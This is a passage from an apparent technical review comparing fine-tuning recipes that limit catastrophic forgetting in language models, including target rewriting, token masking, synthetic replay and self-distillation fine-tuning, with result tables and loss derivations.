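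*Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, adds a middle step. When the unaided answer fails the check, the base model restates the reference. The original reference is kept only if the restatement fails too. The team compared this method directly with target rewriting. In the table, "Other tests" is the average of four general benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

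| Trained on | Measure | Base model | References | Target rewriting | Own answers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | New task | 40.3 | 53.4 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| | Other tests | 64.6 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| MBPP | New task | 22.2 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| | Other tests | 64.6 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions | New task | 64.7 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| | Other tests | 64.6 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 62.1 |

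Asking the model first raised the new-task scores on GSM8K and MBPP, but improved retention over target rewriting by less than a point in every case. Most of the forgetting after training on GSM8K was on the TruthfulQA benchmark, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same recipe on about 48,000 mathematics problems. The model had ten attempts at each problem without the reference solution and, if all of them failed, ten more with it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% of the problems without the reference and another 24% with it, so the remaining 16% kept their original solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shares were 56%, 34% and 10%.

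The team also measured how probable each solution was under the model that would train on it. The figures below are average log-probabilities of whole solutions, so they depend on length as well as style.

| Model | Problems | Reference solution | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solved alone | −184 | −83 |
| | Solved with the reference | −281 | −259 |
| | Not solved | −296 | none |
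| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Solved alone | −193 | −128 |
| | Solved with the reference | −342 | −303 |
| | Not solved | −388 | none |

For Qwen, unaided solutions were far more probable than the reference solutions, but retold solutions were only slightly more probable. This supports Wang and colleagues' objection that a rewrite can look natural when the reference is in view but unnatural when it isn't. It also means the training text stays least familiar on the problems where the model most needs help.

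Across five competition-style mathematics tests, Qwen averaged 21.7% before training, 23.2% after SFT on the references and 30.3% after SFT on the mixed targets. Llama started at 15.4%, fell to 11.4% with the references and rose to 19.1% with the mixed targets. Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics, so these results provide little evidence about forgetting. The models also answered at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which keeps all the randomness in their predictions. Training on its own correct answers may have made each model more consistent without enabling it to solve new problems.

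More elaborate filtering has added little so far. *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares each of the base model's rewrites with its reference, using an encoder that turns sentences into vectors. If the two vectors are similar enough, a separate, stronger model merges the rewrite with the reference several times, and the merged version with the best average score from several judge models becomes the target. Otherwise, the reference remains the target. A similarity filter like this should catch a rewrite that is off topic, but it could easily miss one wrong number.

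Li and colleagues tested the merged answers with ordinary SFT on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 13.7% on law and government, from 8.3% to 10.0% on science and from 13.1% to 14.8% on culture. These scores are consistent with test sets of about 60 to 120 questions, in which case each gain would be one more correct answer. The evidence for reduced forgetting is stronger. The merged answers prevented about two fifths of the loss on a set of open-ended questions and about a third of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions.

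Target rewriting alone did worse in the same study. Averaged over five subject areas, it scored slightly below ordinary SFT on the open-ended questions for two of three small models, and slightly above it for the third. Some of the merging step's advantage may come from the stronger model's contribution.

### Why model-written answers train better

In 2024, Ren and colleagues looked for the reason by training Mistral on 1,000 commonsense questions, with explanations written either by people or by GPT-4. Accuracy on such questions was 68.0% with the human explanations and 72.2% with GPT-4's. The difference was much larger on GSM8K, where Mistral's score fell from 41.3% to 25.8% after training on the human explanations but rose from 41.3% to 46.2% after training on GPT-4's.

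The number of steps GPT-4 spells out does not seem to explain the difference. Mistral reached 30.2% accuracy after training on GPT-4's direct solutions to algebra problems, which averaged about 330 tokens, but only 23.9% after training on longer, step-by-step solutions, which averaged about 450. In the paraphrasing experiment, low-perplexity versions of the same answers trained better. Together, this evidence suggests that familiarity itself helps the model learn.

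GPT-4 is also more capable than Mistral, so Ren and colleagues repeated the test using only Mistral's own text. They gave Mistral two worked examples of the desired style and had it rewrite the references. They also collected the correct answers it produced unaided in five attempts. The table shows accuracy after training, in per cent.

| Targets | GSM8K | MATH algebra | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
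| References | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
| Own correct answers, references elsewhere | 49.1 | 22.7 | 57.8 |
| Own correct answers only | 44.9 | 25.7 | 58.6 |
| Rewritten references that passed the check | 51.0 | 19.6 | 69.0 |

The commonsense results show a weakness of training on a model's own answers. The questions are multiple-choice, so checking only the chosen option lets through lucky guesses along with the bad reasoning behind them. Many of Mistral's "correct" explanations contained such reasoning, and training on them lowered its score by about ten points.

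The algebra results show the opposite problem, a check that discards too much. Only 24% of the rewritten algebra solutions passed, so Mistral trained on 240 problems instead of 1,000. When it trained on the original solutions to those same 240 problems, it scored 17.4%, about two points lower than with the rewritten ones. Ordinary SFT on all 1,000 problems did slightly better than both, so discarding the other 760 lost more than rewriting gained.

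To avoid both problems, the researchers had GPT-4 correct Mistral's own answers, changing as little as possible. This kept every question in the dataset and most of Mistral's wording. Training on the corrected answers gave 31.4% accuracy on algebra, compared with 30.2% for answers written entirely by GPT-4, but accuracy on GSM8K and the commonsense questions was two to four points lower. GPT-4 often failed to fix the errors, and a developer who can afford to have a stronger model correct every answer may not need the smaller model to draft them.

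### Training on only part of the text

Wu and colleagues kept the reference answers as they were and excluded their least probable tokens from the loss. The base model $p_0$ reads each reference once, and the mask $m_n$ removes every token to which it gives a probability below 0.4:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}m_n\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x,y_{<n}),\qquad m_n=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_0(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})\ge 0.4\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

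The masked tokens stay in the text, so the model still reads them when it predicts later tokens, but it isn't trained to produce them. This threshold masked between a fifth and a quarter of all tokens.

Masking is attractive mainly because it takes little compute. The next table compares it with training on the model's own correct answers, which Wu and colleagues obtained by sampling up to 32 answers per question. "Other tasks" and "New task" show the relative change from the base model in per cent, and preparation is measured in GPU time.

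| Model and new task | Method | Other tasks | New task | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | Own answers | −8.1 | +5.7 | 12 hours |
| | Masking | +0.4 | 0.0 | 5 minutes |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | Own answers | −1.7 | +9.1 | 2 days or more |
| | Masking | −2.9 | +7.8 | 8 minutes |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | Own answers | +3.1 | +1.6 | 17 hours |
| | Masking | −0.2 | +3.2 | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | Own answers | +0.3 | +9.6 | 2 days or more |
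| | Masking | −0.3 | +6.4 | 7 minutes |

Both methods kept almost all of the old abilities. Ordinary SFT made the models worse at the new task in all four cases, but neither of these methods did. Target rewriting took 30 to 40 minutes to prepare and did worse than masking on the new task every time.

Wu and colleagues' control experiments cast doubt on their conclusion that improbable tokens cause the forgetting. For Gemma on MBPP, ordinary SFT lowered performance on other tasks by 38.2%. Masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced this drop to 8.6%. Masking the *most* probable quarter, which keeps every improbable token in the training loss, reduced it to 7.9%. If improbable tokens caused the forgetting, masking the most probable ones shouldn't have helped. The ordinary run may have been so close to breaking down that almost any change would have reduced the forgetting. The choice of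 tokens did matter for learning, since both of these masks left the new-task score at least 15% below the base model's.

Ordinary SFT also worked much better with a lower learning rate. For Llama 3 on MBPP, reducing the rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$ cut the drop in performance on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6% and turned a small drop on MBPP into a gain of 1.3%. Masking at the higher rate gained 3.2% on MBPP, a difference of about four of the 378 test problems. Adding a small penalty for KL divergence from the base model also worked almost as well as masking.

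Some of the measured forgetting may be a change in answer format rather than a loss of ability. Mistral scored 31.7% on GSM8K before training, 0% after ordinary SFT on MATH, and 45.4% after SFT with masking. A model that had become worse at arithmetic would still get some easy problems right, so the score of 0% suggests that its answers no longer had the format the scoring program requires.

Masking has not yet shown a safety benefit. Gemma refused about 98% of harmful requests before training on MBPP and still did so after either ordinary SFT or masking, so there was no drop in refusals for masking to prevent.

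Masking improbable tokens may remove the ones most worth learning. Suppose a company trains a model on the sentence "Our head office is in Leeds." The model can predict most of these words but cannot guess "Leeds", so the mask removes the one token it needs to learn the fact. Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics and short programs, where the models already had most of the skill they needed, so this problem would hardly arise.

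A softer version weights each token instead of dropping it. Zhao and colleagues also trained with a loss of this type, known as dynamic fine-tuning, in which the weight is the token's current probability:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{sg}\big[p_\theta(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})\big]\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the weight as a constant when computing gradients. A token with probability 0.01 has one hundredth of its usual influence, but its weight grows if its probability rises during training.

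Weighting the loss improved Qwen's mathematics scores more than changing the text did. With the original references, Qwen's average rose from 23.2% under ordinary SFT to 36.6% under the weighted loss. Adding the mixed targets, which required sampling and retelling solutions, raised it to 42.0%. The same steps raised Llama's average from 11.4% to 22.5% and then to 24.1%, so the mixed targets added less than two points once the loss was weighted.

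Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, apply the weights to whole examples. If $\ell_i$ is the base model's loss on example $i$, that example has weight

$$w_i=\exp(-\ell_i/\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the median loss over the dataset. An example at the median has a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median loss has a weight of 0.05. This formula is the best compromise between two aims, a low average loss under the base model and weights that spread over many examples. Much earlier work on training speed did the reverse and gave hard examples more weight.

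Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on MetaMathQA, another mathematics dataset. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the weighting lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8 points and kept scores on tests of general ability 5.4 points higher. The tradeoff was much better for image classifiers. Ordinary fine-tuning on new categories reduced a small network's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 19.6%, while fine-tuning with the weighting reduced it only to 65.2%. The weighting lowered accuracy on the new categories by about five points. Fine-tuned image classifiers forget far more than the language models here, so there was more forgetting to prevent.

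### Replaying old abilities

A developer can also leave the new text unchanged and mix in examples of what the model should remember. This method, called rehearsal or replay, normally requires some of the old training data. Developers who start from a downloaded chat model rarely have that data, but they can use the model to generate a substitute.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, did this for models that learn several tasks in sequence. They showed the base model two examples of an old task and had it write a similar question and answer. The base model's answers were often poor, so the most recently trained model answered the new question again. The researchers then grouped the results by similarity, kept the most typical members of each group and mixed them into the data for the next task.

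The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with five tasks, including question answering and translation, and scored the overlap between its outputs and reference answers. After all five tasks, the average score was 32.3 without replay, 50.5 when replaying a tenth of the real data from earlier tasks, and 52.6 when replaying the synthetic examples. Training on all five tasks at once instead of in sequence gave 52.8.

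Invented examples worked better than real ones, probably because the model had written the answers itself. Training on them would have mostly preserved its behaviour, while real examples would have kept shifting it towards someone else's wording. These are historical results on a 2023 model. The method also needs about 20 real examples of each old task, so it protects only the abilities a developer thinks to list.

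Later methods don't need the examples. *Magpie* (2024) gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes a plausible request and answers it. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) similarly reconstructs a general instruction dataset from the base model and mixes it with the new material.

In *SelfAug*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Magpie-style replay with target rewriting. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG and RAG-Instruct, two datasets for training models to answer from retrieved documents. In the table, "Document questions" is the score on CRAG's test, which ranges from −100 to 100 and subtracts points for wrong answers. "General tests" is the average over six benchmarks of mathematics, coding, instruction following and knowledge.

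| Trained on | Measure | Base model | References | With replay | Target rewriting | SelfAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | Document questions | −13.1 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| | General tests | 78.0 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| RAG-Instruct | Document questions | −13.1 | −7.2 | −11.2 | −17.0 | −6.2 |
| | General tests | 78.0 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 78.0 |

On CRAG, replay and target rewriting each preserved a point or two of general ability but lost some of the new skill. On RAG-Instruct, where ordinary training had done little damage to general ability, both methods lowered scores on document questions by several points and preserved almost no extra general ability. The researchers observe that target rewriting has trouble with answers that must follow a strict format, such as JSON.

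SelfAug is the team's own method, and it uses the training prompts themselves as replay text. As the model reads a question and its documents, it predicts each next token there too, although ordinary SFT ignores those predictions. SelfAug adds a penalty for changing them:

$$L(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_0(x)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ stands for the next-token predictions along the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method doesn't require generating or checking any text, but it needs the original model's predictions on every prompt during training. It is similar to Li and Hoiem's method for image classifiers and presumably has the same limit, which is that it protects old behaviour only as far as the new prompts trigger it.

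In October 2025, Kevin Lu and the company Thinking Machines Lab proposed repairing forgetting after fine-tuning. Their method is on-policy distillation, with the fine-tuned model as the student and its earlier version as the teacher. Li and colleagues used a form of it as a baseline for *RAFT*. Averaged over three small models, it recovered about a third of the performance lost on open-ended questions and none of that lost on IFEval, while accuracy in the new subjects fell by about half a point. The earlier model never learned the new subjects, so pulling the fine-tuned model towards it can undo some of the new learning as well as the forgetting.

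### Choosing between the recipes

The studies used different models, tasks and learning rates, so we can't rank the methods by their scores. Their requirements and risks are easier to compare.

| Recipe | What it needs | Extra cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target rewriting | References and a check on each rewrite | One generated answer per example | Errors in the rewrites, and text that is still unfamiliar without the reference |
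| Own correct answers, references elsewhere | References and a dependable check | Often 10 to 32 generated answers per question | Lucky guesses pass, and the hardest examples keep their unfamiliar text |
| Own correct answers only | A dependable check | The same | The hardest examples disappear |
| Merged answers | References, a sentence encoder, a stronger model and judges | Several model calls per example | Small factual errors pass the filter |
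| Masking improbable tokens | References | One reading of the data | New facts may go untaught |
| Favouring easy examples | References | One reading of the data | Hard examples count for little |
| Self-written replay | A chat model, and sometimes a few old examples | Extra text to generate and train on | Abilities that the generated text misses have no protection |
| Holding predictions on prompts steady | The original model's predictions | Extra computation during training | Old behaviour outside the new prompts has no protection |

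Masking is the natural first choice for a task the model can nearly do already, because it takes minutes and did about as well as methods that took days. It is a poor way to teach new facts, as is any method that drops the questions the model gets wrong. Replay is safer for new facts because it leaves the new text intact.

Benchmark averages can hide what a model fails to learn when hard examples are filtered out. If a model can solve 60% of the problems in a dataset and trains only on those, it may go from solving them most of the time to nearly always. Its average score will then rise even if it never learns to solve any of the others. Detecting this would require separate scores for the problems that the base model failed in every attempt, which none of these comparisons reports.

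## Learning from the model's own attempts with an informed teacher

Rewriting, filtering and replay use training text that is mostly prepared before training starts. Text that resembled the model's own output at first may resemble it less after a few hundred updates have changed the model's weights. Prepared text also gives the model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method in which the model writes a new answer at every training step, and a copy of the model that is given a demonstration corrects that answer token by token.

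They called it self-distillation fine-tuning. Below, "SDFT" means their method rather than Yang and colleagues' target rewriting. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one, and SDFT relies on this asymmetry. For example, a model that often picks the wrong software tool may recognise the mistake after reading an example of the right call.

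### One training step

SDFT needs a set of prompts, each with a demonstration, which is an expert's answer to that prompt. The student and the teacher start with the same weights. One training step goes as follows:

1. The student reads the prompt alone and writes one answer.
2. The teacher reads the same prompt with the demonstration added. The template presents the demonstration as an example response and ends "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process:".
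3. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's answer as if it were its own and gives its next-token probabilities at every position.
4. A gradient update moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move a small distance towards the student's new weights.

Suppose a user asks whether it is raining, and the model can call either `current_weather` or `forecast`. The demonstration calls `current_weather`. The student writes "The user wants to know about rain, so I will call" and then picks `forecast`. The teacher and student assign nearly the same probabilities to the opening words, so training hardly changes them. For the tool's name, the student gives `forecast` a probability of 0.7 and `current_weather` 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Most of the correction falls on that one token. SFT on the demonstration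 would also have trained the student to copy the expert's opening words.

The correction is less useful after a mistake, because once `forecast` is in the text, the teacher has to score the arguments of a call it would probably not have made.

If $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $\phi$ for the teacher's, the last step is

$$\phi\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\phi$$

The teacher is an exponential moving average of the student. With $\alpha=0.01$, the usual setting, the teacher takes about 70 updates to cover half the distance to a student that has stopped changing. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the two extremes. Freezing the teacher at the base model's weights kept training stable but produced a worse student, because the teacher did not improve as the student learned. When the teacher used the student's current weights, small random changes fed back on themselves and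 training broke down.

The choice between a frozen and a slowly moving teacher may matter little in short runs. Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, a guide to running the method, reports that a rerun of the official code on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 68.0% accuracy on tool calling with the moving teacher and 67.0% with a frozen one, a difference of one question out of 97. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that a frozen teacher becomes outdated over longer training, while one that follows the student quickly can amplify noise. It found that copying the student into the teacher at intervals, and freezing the teacher in between, gave more reliable targets.

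### The loss and its direction

Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT from the reverse KL divergence between the student, which sees only the prompt $x$, and the teacher, which also sees the demonstration $c$:

$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\phi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

Because the model produces one token at a time, this equals a sum of smaller divergences, one for each position in the student's answer:

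$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

The researchers compared several ways of computing the gradient. Using only the tokens the student generated gave noisy updates. Comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position worked best, although this ignores the effect of an early token on later ones. An estimate that includes this effect takes more computation and gave no measurable gain. Sampling several answers per prompt did not measurably help either.

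Although the theory calls for reverse KL, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked best in practice. The student still writes the text, but at each position the two distributions swap places:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<n})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)$$

One likely reason is the way the two losses treat tokens that the student almost never considers. A model computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Let $p_v$ be the student's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ the teacher's. Gradient descent on the two losses pushes the token's raw score up by an amount proportional to

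$$\text{forward: } q_v-p_v\qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p_v\left(\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

In the rain example, the push towards `current_weather` is 0.65 with forward KL and 0.80 with reverse KL, so the direction of the KL hardly matters. If the student had given that tool a probability of only 0.001, the push would be 0.95 with forward KL and 0.01 with reverse KL. Reverse KL can therefore strengthen a choice that the student already makes some of the time, but it is very slow to introduce a new one.

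Ordinary distillation, with a larger teacher, can instead favour reverse KL. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), reverse KL gave higher average accuracy than forward KL whichever model had written the text. It also made the student's answers less varied, which hurt later reinforcement learning. During that stage, one student distilled with reverse KL fell from about 45% to about 36% on a mathematics test, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to 45%.

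It is not certain whether the SDFT experiments used forward or reverse KL. The paper's text recommends forward KL, but its pseudocode uses the reverse-KL gradient. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treat the direction as a known issue in the released code, and they changed it from reverse to forward before running their own comparisons.

### An implicit reward

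SDFT can also be understood as reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. The reward usually comes from a person, a program or another model, but Shenfeld and colleagues show that it can also come from a demonstration.

They start from a standard objective that rewards good answers and penalises distance from the current model $p_k$:

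$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(y,x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_k(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The best possible model for this objective has a known form. It takes the current model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers:

$$p^{*}(y\mid x)\propto p_k(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(y,x)/\beta\big)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y,x)=\beta\left[\log p^{*}(y\mid x)-\log p_k(y\mid x)\right]+C$$

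where $C$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Nobody knows $p^{*}$ in advance. The researchers assume that the current model behaves approximately like $p^{*}$ once it has read a demonstration. After dropping the constants, this leaves

$$r(y,x,c)=\log p(y\mid x,c)-\log p_k(y\mid x)$$

An answer earns a positive reward if the demonstration makes it more likely and a negative one if the demonstration makes it less likely. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) identifies this reward as the pointwise mutual information between the demonstration and the answer. The reward splits into one term per token. In the rain example, `forecast` earns $\log(0.05/0.7)=-2.64$ and `current_weather` would have earned $\log(0.95/0.3)=1.15$. The average reward over the student's answers is exactly the negative of the reverse KL, so raising it is the same as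 lowering the loss. This equivalence does not hold for the forward-KL version.

This reward covers every change that the teacher's prompt makes to the model's behaviour, including unwanted ones, and doesn't measure correctness. For example, SDFT students sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had not been given a text. They learned this from the teacher, whose prompt did include one. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly fixed the problem without lowering accuracy, though Shenfeld and colleagues regard this as a makeshift solution.

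Later experiments suggest that the wording of the prompt can have a large effect. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, so that the student and teacher differed only in whether their instructions asked for a concise or a detailed solution. Even so, 100 training steps changed accuracy and answer length substantially. Surprisingly, answers became shorter when the student was prompted for a concise solution and the teacher for a detailed one.

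*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compared teachers given correct solutions to mathematics problems with teachers given incorrect ones. The training signal they shared dominated the loss. The incorrect solutions were probably near misses, since they came from problems that the expert model had solved at least once. Most of the students' answers also hit the length limit before reaching a result. Both papers concern mathematics, where a model may already have most of the skill. A demonstration should matter more when it shows which tool to use or includes a fact the model has never seen.

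### Testing the informed teacher

The assumption behind the reward holds only if the teacher is good at the task and stays close to the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both conditions on ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which the model reads a tool's documentation and a user's request and must produce the right call.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42% of the examples right without a demonstration and 100% with one. The demonstration contains the right call, so the model could have just copied it. To check, the researchers read 50 of the teacher's answers by hand, and in all of them the reasoning that led to the call was also valid.

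They measured the KL divergence from the base model, which was 0.68 nats for the teacher and 1.26 nats for a model after SFT on the same demonstrations. The teacher therefore produced the right calls while staying closer to the base model than the SFT model did. This matters because Shenfeld and two colleagues had found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that models forget less when they stay closer to their starting distribution. But the teacher had access to the answer and the SFT model did not, so the comparison shows only that a nearby target exists. The student still has to reach that target without seeing the demonstration.

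### Three new skills

The main experiments trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one of three skills: science, tool use, or medicine. The science questions were multiple-choice chemistry problems with demonstrations from GPT-4o, and the tool calls came from ToolAlpaca. For medicine, the model trained on about 20,000 clinical questions, and GPT-5-mini judged its answers to 1,000 others.

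In the table, "New" is accuracy on the skill and "Old" is the average of six general benchmarks. "SFT, then repair" adds Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab's distillation from the original model. "Dynamic fine-tuning" weights the loss by token probability.

| Training | Science: new | Old | Tools: new | Old | Medicine: new | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
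| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT learned the most in all three cases and lost at most one point on the general benchmarks, which is an unusually good combination.

In each run, about half of the performance lost to SFT was on IFEval, the formatting test. Training on science lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 35.3 with SFT and to 66.8 with SDFT. The score on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, fell by seven points after SFT on science but by less than two after SFT on the other skills. SFT seems to have damaged the model's flexibility about format more than its knowledge.

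Shenfeld and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs for every method, which makes their comparison fairer than Yang and colleagues'. However, they kept the version of each model with the best validation score on the new skill, so an SFT run that learned slightly less but forgot far less would not appear in the table. Joshi and colleagues, who did tune SFT for retention, dispute SDFT's advantage.

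The gain on tool calling is also less certain than it looks, because the released test has only 97 questions and SDFT's 7.4-point lead over SFT amounts to about seven of them. In Thinking Machines' rerun, the lead was two questions (68.0% against 66.0%). The rerun also tested the models on science, which they had not been trained on. The SFT model scored 36.9% and the SDFT model 33.3%. Both scores are slightly above the 32.1% that Shenfeld and colleagues measured for the base model, so SFT caused no forgetting on that test that SDFT could have prevented.

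To test whether SDFT had only made the model more consistent, the researchers gave each model up to 128 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. The SDFT model solved more questions than both the base model and the SFT model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned to solve new problems.

### Learning skills in sequence

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on the three skills in turn. With SFT, each skill declined soon after training moved to the next, while with SDFT the model improved on each new skill and largely kept the earlier ones.

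Thinking Machines ran a shorter version with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger and newer model, using low-rank adapters and a frozen teacher. The model learned tool calling, then science. Scores are accuracy in per cent.

| Learning rate | Method | After tools: tools | After tools: science | After science: tools | After science: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Base model | 62 | 46 | – | – |
| 0.0001 | SFT | 8 | 37 | 65 | 57 |
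| | SDFT | 64 | 45 | 62 | 57 |
| 0.0005 | SFT | 67 | 29 | 68 | 64 |
| | SDFT | 66 | 47 | 62 | 64 |
| 0.001 | SFT | 69 | 37 | 8 | 65 |
| | SDFT | 67 | 54 | 35 | 61 |

In the first stage, training on tool calls lowered the SFT models' science scores by 9 to 17 points, while the SDFT models' scores fell by at most one point and sometimes rose.

The second stage supports it less clearly. At the middle learning rate, the SFT model finished ahead of the SDFT model on tool calling and tied with it on science. Thinking Machines reports that the SDFT model retained 94% of its tool-calling performance, but its final score of 62% equals the base model's, so it had lost everything it gained in the first stage. That gain was only four questions, which makes any measure of retention unreliable. Output-format failures probably caused the two SFT scores of 8%, since the model with the lowest learning rate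 went back up to 65% after training on science.

SDFT's advantage here is that it was less sensitive to the learning rate. This helps because a developer who doesn't yet know which old abilities will matter can't tune the rate to preserve them. But even SDFT lost almost half of its tool-calling accuracy at the highest rate.

### New facts and unwritten reasoning

To test learning of new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. The strict score counts only fully correct answers, and the lenient score also counts partly correct ones. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025, depend on the new facts without asking for them.

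| Method | Strict | Lenient | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Base model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The SDFT model performed nearly as well as a model that could look up the article. Its result on indirect questions is more impressive, because a model that had only memorised answers would struggle with them.

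But the SDFT teacher's prompt contained both the article and the answer, while SFT used only the questions and answers. The strict score fell to 75% when the researchers gave the teacher only the article, and was lower still when they gave it only the answer. So SDFT learned fewer facts than SFT when both had the same information. A fairer baseline would have trained on the articles as well as the questions.

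SDFT may be particularly useful for models that reason at length before answering. Many datasets contain only short answers, and SFT on them also trains the model to reason less. The researchers tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, with medical demonstrations that contained no reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 31.2% | 4,612 |
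| After SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| After SDFT | 43.7% | 4,180 |

The SDFT teacher is given the short answer but still produces its usual reasoning, so the student has no short target to copy. SFT shortened answers by 29% and SDFT by 9%. But Thinking Machines warns that SDFT is likely to work poorly on newer Qwen models with long reasoning unless the developer first regenerates the demonstrations for them.

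### Training on the teacher's answers

The student could also learn from answers that the teacher writes before training, which would take much less compute. Shenfeld and colleagues tried this on tool calling in two ways, and neither matched SDFT. One was SFT on the teacher's answers. The other used the same answers but matched the teacher's full probabilities at each token. Offline distillation did beat ordinary SFT.

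This ablation is close to a direct comparison with target rewriting, which also trains on fixed answers written with the reference in view. It differs in using another prompt and not checking the final answer, although the teacher was always right on this task. The result suggests that some of SDFT's gain comes from correcting the student's own attempts, and not only from the familiar wording of the targets. The ablation measured only accuracy on the new skill, so we can't tell from it whether fixed answers from the same teacher would cause more forgetting.

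### Costs and limits

SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and about four times as long, because the student has to write an answer for every training example. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that repairing a model after SFT also takes extra training. Reinforcement learning usually takes even more computation than SDFT, since many of its methods need a group of answers to each prompt instead of one.

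The method also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT scored 3.3 points below SFT with the 3B version of Qwen2.5, 4.0 points above it with the 7B version and 6.9 points above it with the 14B version. Three sizes of one model family on one task are weak evidence for a general trend, but the trend is plausible because a smaller model learns less from a demonstration and is therefore a worse teacher.

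SDFT is a poor way to change how a model writes. The researchers found it difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step first. The teacher keeps the base model's style and passes it on, which was an advantage with Olmo but is a drawback when the developer wants a different style.

### Scoring the reference answer

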